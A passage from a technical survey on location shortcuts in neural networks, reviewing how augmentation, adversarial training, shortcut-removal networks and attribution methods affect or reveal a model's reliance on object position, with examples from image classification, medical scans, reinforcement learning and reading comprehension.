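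These gains can't all come from position, because the method also changes the objects' backgrounds and sizes. As with CLIP, a preference for the centre isn't necessarily a location shortcut.

A robot policy in *Point What You Mean* (2025) gives a clearer example of position reliance. The policy receives an image with a box marking its target. In one task, the robot picks up an egg from a tray that may move by up to 10 centimetres after someone draws the box. A policy that memorises the box's coordinates would reach for the wrong place. Policies trained with random shifts of the box succeeded 80.0% of the time at picking up an egg and 76.6% at placing one. Without the shifts, the rates were 20.0% and 15.0%.

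Removing the shifts hardly changed the results of two other tests, one of picking (92.5% with the shifts and 95.0% without) and one of placing (90.0% in both cases). The shifts helped only when the coordinates became misleading, as you would expect if the shifts had removed a shortcut. However, the robot had to choose an action rather than a class.

The experiments above on ordinary classifiers are less direct, because none of them trained a network with augmentation on data where location fully determined the class and then swapped the classes' locations. The overlap calculation predicts that a network trained with small crops would fail this test and that one trained with uniform placement would pass, at least if it couldn't recover the original positions in some other way.

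### New cues and lost objects

A shift can leave traces that reveal the original position. Suppose stars are always at pixel 40 in a row and moons always at pixel 60. Moving an image t pixels to the right leaves an empty strip t pixels wide on the left, which the software fills with black or another colour. Whatever the value of t, a star is still 40 pixels from the strip's right edge and a moon 60, so a network that can detect that edge can use the distance to tell them apart. Even a perfectly translation-invariant network could use this cue, because the object and the edge move together.

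The filler strip is invisible if it matches a plain background, as it would with stars and moons on black. Photographs can be cropped from inside a larger picture, which leaves no strip to fill. ForAug also needs no filler because it moves only the object. Pasted objects can have visible edges, so Nauen and colleagues soften the outlines slightly.

Large crop shifts can also remove the part of the image that the network needs. *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) reports this for light patterns distorted by turbulence. A small convolutional network kept its accuracy with random crop shifts of up to 16 pixels, but its accuracy dropped sharply with larger ones. ResNet-18's accuracy rose slightly at 16 pixels and fell more gradually with larger shifts.

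But losing the object in some crops isn't always harmful. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) studies networks that learn from pairs of altered, unlabelled images. Random crops kept between 8% and 100% of an image's area, so the two images in a pair didn't always contain the same object. Cropping was still the most helpful alteration for two tasks that depended on recognising an object.

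Finally, removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object are both misleading cues to the type of car. Position wasn't one of the cues in UrbanCars, but the same thing could happen with it. In the stars and moons example, placing every shape at random makes location useless, but a network could switch to using the shapes' size instead. Swapping the positions would then reveal no problem, even though the network still ignored shape.

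## Does adversarial training remove the location shortcut?

Adversarial training can remove a location shortcut only if the adversary can move the object far enough. The most common version makes faint changes to pixels without moving the objects, so position predicts the class just as well as before.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

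min over θ of the average of [ max over t in T of L(f_θ(t(x)), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, x is an image with label y, and T is the set of changes that the adversary may make. Methods with very different sets T share the name:

| Adversary | Allowed changes | Can it move the object? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel changes | Adding any pattern δ whose size is at most ε | Not with the usual budgets |
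| Worst-case shifts and rotations | Moving or turning the whole image a little | Yes, by a few pixels |
| Learned adversary | Repainting by a second network, with a penalty for large changes | Only at a high cost |

The budget ε depends on how you measure δ. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, common budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for l∞ and 0.5 for l2.

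### Is position a robust cue?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave an influential explanation of pixel attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, which predict the label on ordinary images but which a faint pattern can reverse. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature g is robust if the average of

min over allowed δ of y · g(x + δ)

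is still positive, meaning that g points to the right class on average even after the worst allowed change. Adversarial training makes non-robust features useless, so the network has to rely on robust ones. (The cause of pixel attacks is still under debate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network packs many features into fewer dimensions.)

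A robust feature can still be a shortcut, and a calculation suggests that position is robust. Moving a 4 by 4 block of brightness 1 to a new place on a black background sets 16 pixels to 0 and 16 others to 1, so the l∞ distance between the two images is 1 and the l2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. An adversary can make the position ambiguous by going half that distance, to an image with a half-bright block in each place. This takes an l∞ budget of 0.5, about 16 times the common one, or an l2 budget of 2.8, about 6 times the common one.

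A network can therefore withstand the pixel adversary using location alone. In the stars and moons problem, it could ignore every pixel darker than 0.5 and answer "star" if most of the remaining pixels are in the star quarters. No l∞ change of 8/255 would affect its answer on any training image.

A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because an adversary strong enough to disguise an object's location could also disguise its shape. Suppose that a star of 1,200 pixels and a moon of 1,000 share 700 pixels when drawn in the same place. Turning the star into the moon changes 800 pixels, an l2 distance of 28, while moving the star to another quarter of the image changes 2,400 pixels, a distance of 49.

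These calculations show what the training objective permits, but not what a trained network does. The pixel-adversary experiments below test other misleading cues, and none swaps the positions of the classes' objects after training.

### When adversarial training increases reliance on a shortcut

Training against pixel changes can make a network rely more on a misleading cue, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show with a linear model. The model predicts a number Y from features X as the weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩. Y depends only on the core features, but the spurious features are correlated with them. For an adversary with an l_p budget of ε, the worst squared error is

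max (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The adversary adds ε times the size of the weights to the error, so training favours small weights. What counts as small depends on the attack. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are nearly identical. The model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each, and its predictions would hardly differ, but the penalties would:

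| Attack | Size of the weights | Core feature only (1, 0) | Both features (½, ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| l2 | Root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| l∞ | Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |

Under l1 and l2 attacks, also using the spurious feature reduces the damage, because the adversary has to divide its perturbation among the features. Under l∞ attacks it doesn't help, because the adversary can change every feature by the full ε at once. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, it needs a weight of only 1/6 instead of ½ to contribute the same amount to the output, and the penalty falls from 1 to 0.67.

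Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with two core features and three spurious ones. Reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget under l1 and l2 attacks. Under l∞ attacks, it rose only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. Models that used all the features were also more vulnerable than core-only models when the link between the core and spurious features broke.

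An object's position probably meets the l∞ condition, since moving an object changes pixels by their full brightness. In the fully connected network, location also separated stars from moons eleven times as widely as size did. However, in the linear model the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, whereas an object's shape and position are in the same pixels.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on real networks by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones, using backgrounds as the misleading cue. In ImageNet-9, a dataset of nine broad classes, they replaced each object's background with one from either the same class or a random class. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds, and this drop was larger than in the ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with l2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained with l∞ attacks. For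 ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

They also trained a new final layer for each network on pictures of land birds and water birds, 95% of which had a matching background. Switching to the wrong background reduced accuracy more in all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l∞ networks than in the ordinary ones. In some wider networks, l∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the theory doesn't explain.

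A shortcut can even help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the common l∞ budget. The tint usually matched the class. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept that link. This contradicts the simple view that networks are vulnerable to pixel attacks because they rely on spurious features.

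### A shortcut made of one pixel

Location matters more directly in *One-Pixel Shortcut* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), which presents a method meant to stop people from training networks on images without permission. For each CIFAR-10 class, the method sets one pixel to the same extreme colour, at the same position, in every training image. It considers 1,024 positions and eight colours, and picks the combination with the largest average change relative to how much that change varies between images.

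A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after training on clean images. When the experimenters added the coloured pixels to other images at random, the network predicted the class associated with the pixel for 72.43% of them.

The cue is mostly the pixel's position, although colour makes it much stronger. Accuracy on clean images, which falls as the network relies more on the pixel, was 46.22% when each class had a fixed position but random colours, and 85.34% when each had a fixed colour but varying positions. Standard training already included random crops and flips, so these did not remove the cue.

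Wu and colleagues then compared other training methods. They also tested an older kind of shortcut, a faint pattern over the whole image that goes with the class and changes no value by more than 8/255. The accuracies on clean test images were:

| Training method | Clean training data | One-pixel shortcut | Faint pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% |
| Adversarial, l∞ budget 8/255 | 82.72% | 11.08% | 83.02% |
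| Adversarial, l2 budget 0.5 | 87.68% | 43.26% | 71.00% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 1 | 82.58% | 50.29% | 81.75% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 2 | 73.45% | 73.70% | 74.51% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 25.83% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 51.66% |
| RandAugment and l∞ adversarial | 85.50% | 44.86% | 85.06% |

(Cutout blanks out a random square, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes to the image.)

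Training against the l∞ adversary removed the faint-pattern shortcut, because the adversary can cancel the pattern. With the coloured pixel, the network remained almost useless, because the pixel's values differ from the original by up to 1, which is too much for this adversary to cancel. The l2 adversary can use its whole budget on one pixel. Repainting a pixel changes three colour values by at most 1 each, a distance of at most √3, or about 1.7, which is consistent with the shortcut's effect disappearing only at a budget of 2. But a budget that large reduced accuracy to about 73% even with clean training data.

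Adding l∞ adversarial training to RandAugment lowered accuracy by 26 points when the shortcut was present, but by only 9 points on clean data. Training against faint changes therefore seems to have made the network rely more on the pixel, as Moayeri's theory would suggest for a cue with a large scale.

The experiment supports the calculation about the block, since both cues involve pixel changes far above the l∞ budget. However, Cutout can cover a coloured pixel and leave the rest of the picture intact, whereas it can't hide an object's position without covering the object. Cutout was also less effective against larger marks, with accuracy falling from 61.68% to 20.15% when each class had four coloured pixels instead of one.

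### Training on the worst shift

An adversary that moves the image attacks position more directly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the adversary rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images.

Pixel attacks usually find a damaging change by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This works badly for shifts and rotations because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 62.69% of images correctly against the gradient search, but only 2.80% when the researchers tried a grid of 775 combinations of shift and rotation. Trying the whole grid at every training step would take too long, so they drew ten random combinations for each image and trained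 on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-ten method made training take about six times as long.

The headline results combine shifts with rotations. For position, the accuracy under the worst shift alone is more informative:

| Dataset | Standard | Pixel adversary (l∞) | Random shifts and rotations | Worst of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 89.80% | 34.13% | 98.66% | 99.01% |
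| CIFAR-10 | 66.17% | 59.02% | 79.01% | 83.01% |
| ImageNet | 60.42% | not tested | 45.72% | 61.18% |

Worst-of-ten training did better than training with random changes on every dataset, but against shifts alone on ImageNet it hardly improved on standard training, which already includes random crops. Most of its gain on ImageNet under combined shifts and rotations, from 31.42% to 52.76% accuracy, must therefore come from coping with rotations. The networks were still vulnerable when the experimenters placed images on a larger black canvas so that moving them cut nothing off.

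These tests measure shift sensitivity, because an object's position gave no deliberate clue to its class. But you can use the earlier row of pixels, where the two classes are 16 pixels apart, to work out how worst-case shifts would affect a location shortcut. With shifts of up to 8 pixels, the adversary can move objects of both classes to the midpoint, where a rule based on position alone can do no better than guessing. Random shifts of the same size leave that rule 100% accurate.

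Worst-of-ten training relies on chance to produce a damaging shift. If shifts can be up to 12 pixels, one in six moves an object past the halfway point, so ten random shifts include at least one of these 84% of the time. A rule that divides the row at the halfway point would then be right on only 16% of the training images, compared with 83% when each image gets a single random shift.

Even with the perfect adversary, a network could still learn the mixed rule described earlier, which uses shape where the two classes' ranges overlap and position everywhere else. That rule can fail when the classes swap places, because training covers the swapped arrangement only if the shifts reach 16 pixels, the distance between the classes. With the 3-pixel limit used for CIFAR-10, this kind of position cue would remain perfectly reliable.

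A network might also infer the original position from the strip that a shift leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues usually filled this strip with black, and networks trained that way did much worse when the test images had mirrored pixels there instead. This shows that the filler affects the networks, but not that they use it to locate objects.

Later work varies the method. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) trains on the worst transformation and adds a penalty, ‖G(x) − G(x̂)‖², on the difference between the network's outputs for an image x and its transformed copy x̂. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more general approach that uses a model of any unwanted variation to generate the worst-case training examples. In principle, that model could cut out the object and move it across a fixed background, which would be a worst-case version of ForAug's random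 pasting.

### A trade-off between pixels and shifts

Adding shift training to pixel training might remove the shortcut, but the two kinds of robustness can conflict. In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove a trade-off in a simple statistical setting. In their experiments, networks become progressively less robust to shifts and rotations as the pixel changes in training get larger. Engstrom and colleagues found an extreme case on MNIST, where pixel training lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 89.80% to 34.13%. On CIFAR-10, however, the pixel-trained network kept about the same share of its original accuracy as the ordinary one.

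Making a network shift invariant can also make it less robust to adversarial attacks. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* with two images, one of a white dot on grey and the other of a black dot in the same place. If grey is 0, the dot is +1 or −1. If a linear classifier uses only the dot's pixel, an adversary needs an l2 change of 1 to reach the decision boundary.

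A linear classifier that gives the same answer after every circular shift must weight all d pixels equally. It can use only the sum of the pixels, which an adversary can cancel with a tiny change to every pixel. The required l2 change is 1/√d, or about 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling has the same decision boundary. A real shift-invariant network behaved much as the formula predicts.

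They then varied the shift invariance of a network with one convolutional layer on MNIST by changing its circular padding. Increasing the padding from 0 to 28 pixels raised consistency under random shifts from 18.06% to 97.80%, and the more invariant networks were less robust to pixel attacks. Among the large convolutional networks they compared on ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent under shifts and the most robust, but it differs from the others in many more ways.

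Whether shift invariance makes a network less robust to adversaries depends on the data. In one artificial dataset, the classes were random patterns, and adversaries needed an average change of 0.113 to fool a fully connected network but only 0.033 to fool a shift-invariant one. In another, the classes were waves of different frequencies, and the shift-invariant network was more robust, with an average of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected one. Shifting a wave gives a combination of the same two basic waves, so invariance adds little variety to the data.

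In the dot example, position did not predict the class, yet the classifier still became more robust by relying on a particular location. Pixel adversarial training may therefore reward a network for treating locations differently, which would leave more position information available for a shortcut. This is an inference, since neither study tested a location shortcut.

Training can reduce the conflict between robustness to spatial changes and robustness to L-infinity changes. Kamath and colleagues propose gradually making both kinds of change harder during training, and report that this improves both kinds of robustness. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between the two adversaries was essential for a good balance, but even its best method was less robust than specialised networks in all but one of the settings tested.

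### Learning to erase a shortcut

The adversaries described so far follow fixed rules about what they may change. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) instead train a second network, the lens, to find and remove shortcuts. They use it in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from labels that a program can generate, such as the angle by which the program rotated a photograph. A watermark can reveal the rotation, so the network may learn to find text instead of recognising objects.

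The method works as follows:

1. The lens receives an image x and produces an altered image L(x) of the same size.
2. The main network F tries to solve the task from L(x), and training adjusts its weights to reduce the task loss.
3. Training adjusts the lens to increase the task loss while keeping the altered image close to the original. Its own loss is −(task loss) + λ‖x − L(x)‖², where a larger λ allows less change.
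4. The main network also trains on unaltered images in most of the tasks. Later classifiers receive its features for both versions, in case the removed cue turns out to be useful.

The idea is that a cue that is easy for the main network to learn should also be easy for the lens to find. To test this, the researchers added a small arrow near the corner of each CIFAR-10 image to reveal its rotation. They trained a simple classifier on the network's frozen features to recognise the objects. Its accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% when the images had no arrow. With coloured fringes as the shortcut, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

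On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the gains were 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points across four self-supervised tasks. The lens also beat a simple pixel adversary on all four, though by only 0.2 points on one. It gave no gain on the same test with SimCLR, a stronger self-supervised method that already alters its training images heavily. The share of decisions based on shape instead of texture did rise, from 28.86% to more than 40%.

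One of the four tasks was to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. Colour fringes from the camera's lens reveal this, and the trained lens network mainly altered those fringes. It therefore removed a visual clue to position without moving the objects.

Removing an object's own location would incur a much larger penalty. Under the squared penalty, erasing the 4 by 4 block adds 16λ to the loss and moving it adds 32λ, so training would favour erasing the object over moving it. The results on photographs suggest something similar. When Minderer and colleagues lowered λ, the lens altered more of each animal, first the eyes and nose and later the legs as well. Changing the colour of a whole patch seems to have incurred too large a penalty, because the researchers still had to standardise colours by hand.

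*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) uses a similar adversary in ordinary supervised classification and trains the classifier on the altered images. This suits a shortcut confined to a small part of the image, such as a logo or the metal token in the hospital X-rays, because the adversary can paint over it without changing the object. The adversary can't remove an object's location this way.

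## Does reliance on position occur outside constructed tests, and should it always be removed?

Most of the evidence for location shortcuts comes from data that researchers designed to contain them. Networks also pick up similar cues from X-rays, video games and text, but the cue can be a mark that happens to lie in a corner, or a direction to move in, rather than an object's absolute position.

### Photographs with the subject in the middle

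Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the frame. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined how much this affects standard test sets. They resized each photograph to a range of sizes and cropped it around nine points in a three-by-three grid. They counted a photograph as solvable at a point if the classifier got it right at any size.

With ResNet-50, the centre was the best of the nine points on every dataset. On ImageNet and most of the other datasets, it beat the worst point by about 1 to 5 percentage points. The gap was about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers, and 23 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses. Enlarging the ImageNet-A photographs and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. A network could therefore improve its score on this benchmark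 by focusing on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

The centre is an absolute position, but centre bias isn't a location shortcut, because it affects every class. It helps a network find an object but not classify it. The test is also more informative about the datasets than about the networks, because even a perfectly translation-invariant classifier would do worse on crops around outer points, which often miss the object.

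### Marks on medical scans

A mark on an X-ray can determine a network's prediction, as when a metal token revealed the hospital to a pneumonia classifier. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied how this depends on the data by assembling sets of X-rays in which pneumonia rates differed by varying amounts between hospital systems. The more the rates differed, the more the network used the hospital to make its predictions, and it did poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the scanner in intensive care is used on sicker patients than the one for outpatients.

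*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reports that a classifier's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was tested on a different dataset. It warns that misleading cues are very likely when the scans with and without the disease come from different sources. A drop like this doesn't show which cue was responsible, because two datasets can differ in many ways. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 study of COVID-19 X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues as part of the evidence that traces of how a scan was taken or handled can correlate with the diagnosis.

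The misleading cue in Zech's data is the hospital, not a position, but a network may still use the position of a token or label to help recognise it. When Wu and colleagues planted coloured pixels in photographs, a fixed position mattered more than a fixed colour. To separate the effects of the token's position and appearance in X-rays, you would have to move the token without moving the patient.

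### An agent that learned to go right

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of labelled examples. In CoinRun, a simple video game for studying it, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward for reaching a coin. By default the coin is at the right-hand end, so the agent earns the same reward whether it heads for the coin or for the end of the level. The game already had this flaw before anyone used it to study shortcuts.

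Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

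An agent on its way to the end of a level will run into some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports results for an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference doesn't show that the trained agent had partly learned the right goal, because it could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran on past the coins it missed.

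To find out what the agent was aiming for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so its rule was apparently "move right" rather than "go to the end". The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent had therefore learned to use a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the critic had learned to use a location.

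Neither is quite a shortcut based on absolute position, since the end of a level is a place in the game rather than a position in the image. A maze game comes closer. Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they placed it at random in the test, the agent still went to the corner.

A little variety in training can be enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the test levels.

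The maze agent's reliance on location was harder to remove. It persisted until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still worked fairly well. An agent that goes there and then looks around will find any cheese nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin gets nothing.

### Answers in the first sentence

SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, asks questions about short passages. A model answers by marking where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, picked out the 28,263 training questions whose answers are in the first sentence, from a total of 87,599, and trained three language models on these alone. They then tested the models on ordinary questions. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

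| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, with passages cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

The random sample is the same size, so a lack of data doesn't explain the low scores in the third row. That BERT model scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else. The cue here is absolute position, counted from the start of the passage. XLNet's relative position encodings reduced the problem only slightly.

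The fourth row is surprising because cutting off the rest of the passage doesn't change the answers' positions. The likely explanation is that knowing the answer is in the first sentence rules nothing out when the passage has only one sentence, so the model has to use the question.

In practice, people would train a model on the full training set, not the skewed one. About a third of the answers in the full set are in the first sentence, and BERT trained on it did equally well on answers in the first sentence (88.68) and elsewhere (88.61). The natural skew was too weak to make the model visibly dependent on position.

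Ko and colleagues also found a way to train on the skewed data without learning the skew. During training, they give each word a bonus that depends on how often answers occur in its part of the passage:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's own probability that the answer starts (or ends) at word i, log bᵢ is the bonus, and g is its weight. The bonus already accounts for the position of the answers, so the model gains little by learning where they occur. At test time, the model uses only pᵢ.

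BERT's overall score rose more when the bonus was larger. In the skewed set, log bᵢ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest, so the bonus favours the first sentence by a factor of e^g. With g fixed at 1, this factor is 2.7, and the score rose from 37.48 to 42.24. When the model could learn g, g averaged 7.42, a factor of about 1,700, and the score rose to 81.64.

This method would probably not work on the stars and moons, because position determines the class completely, and a strong enough bonus would let the network fit the training data without learning shape. In SQuAD, the model still has to learn to find the right words within the first sentence, even with the bonus.

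### Camera traces and cluttered tables

Some recent examples of shortcut learning resemble reliance on position but have little to do with it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied why image encoders retain barely visible traces of the camera and of JPEG compression. They gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied how often its images used that setting. As images used their class's setting more often, the setting became easier to read from the encoder's features, and compression interfered more with recognising the class.

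Weak correlations in ordinary photographs may also affect what a network learns. A network trained on images with random compression settings retained less information about compression than one trained on the original ImageNet. But random compression is also a form of data augmentation, which could explain some of the difference.

These traces run through the whole image, so the cue isn't an absolute position, and moving the object would not reveal it.

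In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four robot models on eight simulated tasks, then put three to five irrelevant objects at random places on the table. With the extra objects, π0.5's success rate on a coffee-making task fell from 90% to 58%, and SmolVLA's on a kitchen task fell from 75% to 18%. When the researchers also trained π0.5 to direct its attention to the relevant objects and the robot, it succeeded at the coffee task 92% of the time without the extra objects and 85% with them.

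Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts in the scene, but clutter could also confuse a robot that has not learned any shortcuts. The policy in *Point What You Mean* that failed when its target moved is better evidence of reliance on position, because using the old coordinates would have led it to the wrong place.

### How to detect reliance in a trained network

Swapping objects' positions is still the most direct test of whether a network relies on position, but you have to suspect that it does beforehand and be able to move the objects. Moving them is easy with shapes on a black background and harder in a photograph, where it changes the scene.

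Another method is to move the same object across the image and map the network's accuracy at each position. The map shows where the network fails, but not why. The network may have lost part of the object at the edge, or its training images may have had no objects there.

The map can even hide a location shortcut completely. The made-up network with the score s + 2q answers "star" in the star quarters and "moon" in the others, so if every quarter has equal numbers of stars and moons, it scores 50% everywhere and the map is flat. Separate maps for the two classes would reveal the shortcut, with 100% for stars and 0% for moons in the star quarters, and the reverse in the moon quarters.

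**Removing channels.** You can also look for position inside the network and remove it. In their study of global pooling, Islam and colleagues did this with DeepLabv3, which they used to segment street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They mirrored each image from left to right and measured how much the global average of each of 2,048 channels changed. They then set the channels that changed most to zero, without retraining the network. The overlap between predicted and true regions was:

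| Channels removed | Most changed by mirroring | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Unlike a probe, this shows that the network uses these channels, but it is less clear that the network uses them for position. Mirroring an image changes which way objects face as well as where they are, so a channel that responds to cars facing left would rank high wherever the cars were.

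Islam and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the ranking with mirrored filters. But this control doesn't seem to answer it. If f̃ and x̃ are the mirrored filter and image, then (ignoring the border)

Σ f̃[j] · x[t − j] = Σ f[j] · x̃[−t − j], summed over j.

Mirroring the filter therefore gives the same feature map as mirroring the image, only reversed, with the same global average. Apart from small effects of uneven downsampling, the control should reproduce the original ranking. The ranking also favours channels with large values, and removing those could do more damage whatever they encode.

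A comparison between the two sides of the image is more convincing. Islam and colleagues looked for channels that respond more strongly to pedestrians on the left than on the right, and for channels that do the opposite. Removing ten "left" channels lowered the score for the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing ten "right" channels lowered the same score by 0.08. The gap grew as they removed more channels, and the right half gave consistent results. The network apparently uses partly different channels for the two sides. But it could have a separate pedestrian detector for each side without treating the side as evidence for the class.

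**Attribution maps.** An attribution method highlights the pixels that most influenced an answer. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and fine-tuned ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square, which wasn't in the test image.

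Bacha and George therefore traced the error back to the training images. For each one, they calculated

S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. S is high if a training step on the first image would also reduce the loss on the second. They then measured how S responds to each pixel of the training image. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. When they increased the share of sheep images that had the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the method gave the square more importance.

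A location shortcut would be much harder to find with an attribution map, because the map shows which pixels matter but not whether the network uses their pattern or their position. If a network classifies a star by the quarter of the image it is in, the map will highlight the star, just as it would if the network used the star's shape. Even with the red square, you would need to move it to another corner to find out whether the corner was part of the cue.

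Achara and colleagues propose a method with the same difficulty. It compares attribution maps from three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained on more balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected shortcut attribute. It then groups images with similar patterns, because a shortcut may affect only part of a dataset. The method suits shortcuts in the background or in a label on a scan. But if the suspected attribute is the object's location, all three maps would probably highlight the object, so comparing them would reveal little.

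### When position is worth keeping

Position can be useful when images have a stable layout. Murase's small network, for example, outlined chest X-rays far better when it was given coordinates. In their study of padding, Islam and colleagues argue that position also helps with street scenes but can harm texture recognition, where location has little to do with the class.

Their evidence for street scenes is modest, since DeepLabv3 did only slightly better with zero padding than with reflection padding, which can make position harder to read. The difference was larger for textures, and in the opposite direction. The accuracies on two texture datasets, GTOS-Mobile and DTD, were:

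| Dataset and network | No padding | Zero padding | Reflection padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTOS-Mobile, ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| GTOS-Mobile, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| DTD, ResNet-34 | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.4% |
| DTD, ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

Reflection padding did better than zero padding in every case, which fits the idea that position information hurts performance. But reflection also continues a texture beyond the image's edge, where zero padding cuts it off, and that alone might explain the improvement. Networks without padding did worst, which Islam and colleagues attribute to border effects.

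Kayhan and van Gemert are right that a network should use location where it truly separates the classes, but a training set can't establish that location does so. A link between position and class looks the same in the training data whether it comes from how the world is arranged or from how someone collected the images. The link is a useful prior if it also holds where people will use the network, and otherwise it is a shortcut.

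Whether using position improves accuracy depends on how often its link to the class holds. Suppose that shape and position each give a noisy score, as in the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, and that shape alone classifies 90% of objects correctly and position alone 85%. The best combination classifies 95.0% correctly. If position becomes unrelated to the class, the same combination's accuracy falls to 79.3%, and if the link is reversed, to 63.5%. The accuracy of shape alone stays at 90% throughout. If the link holds for some objects and is reversed for the rest, the combination is more accurate than shape alone only when the link holds for more than about 84% of objects.

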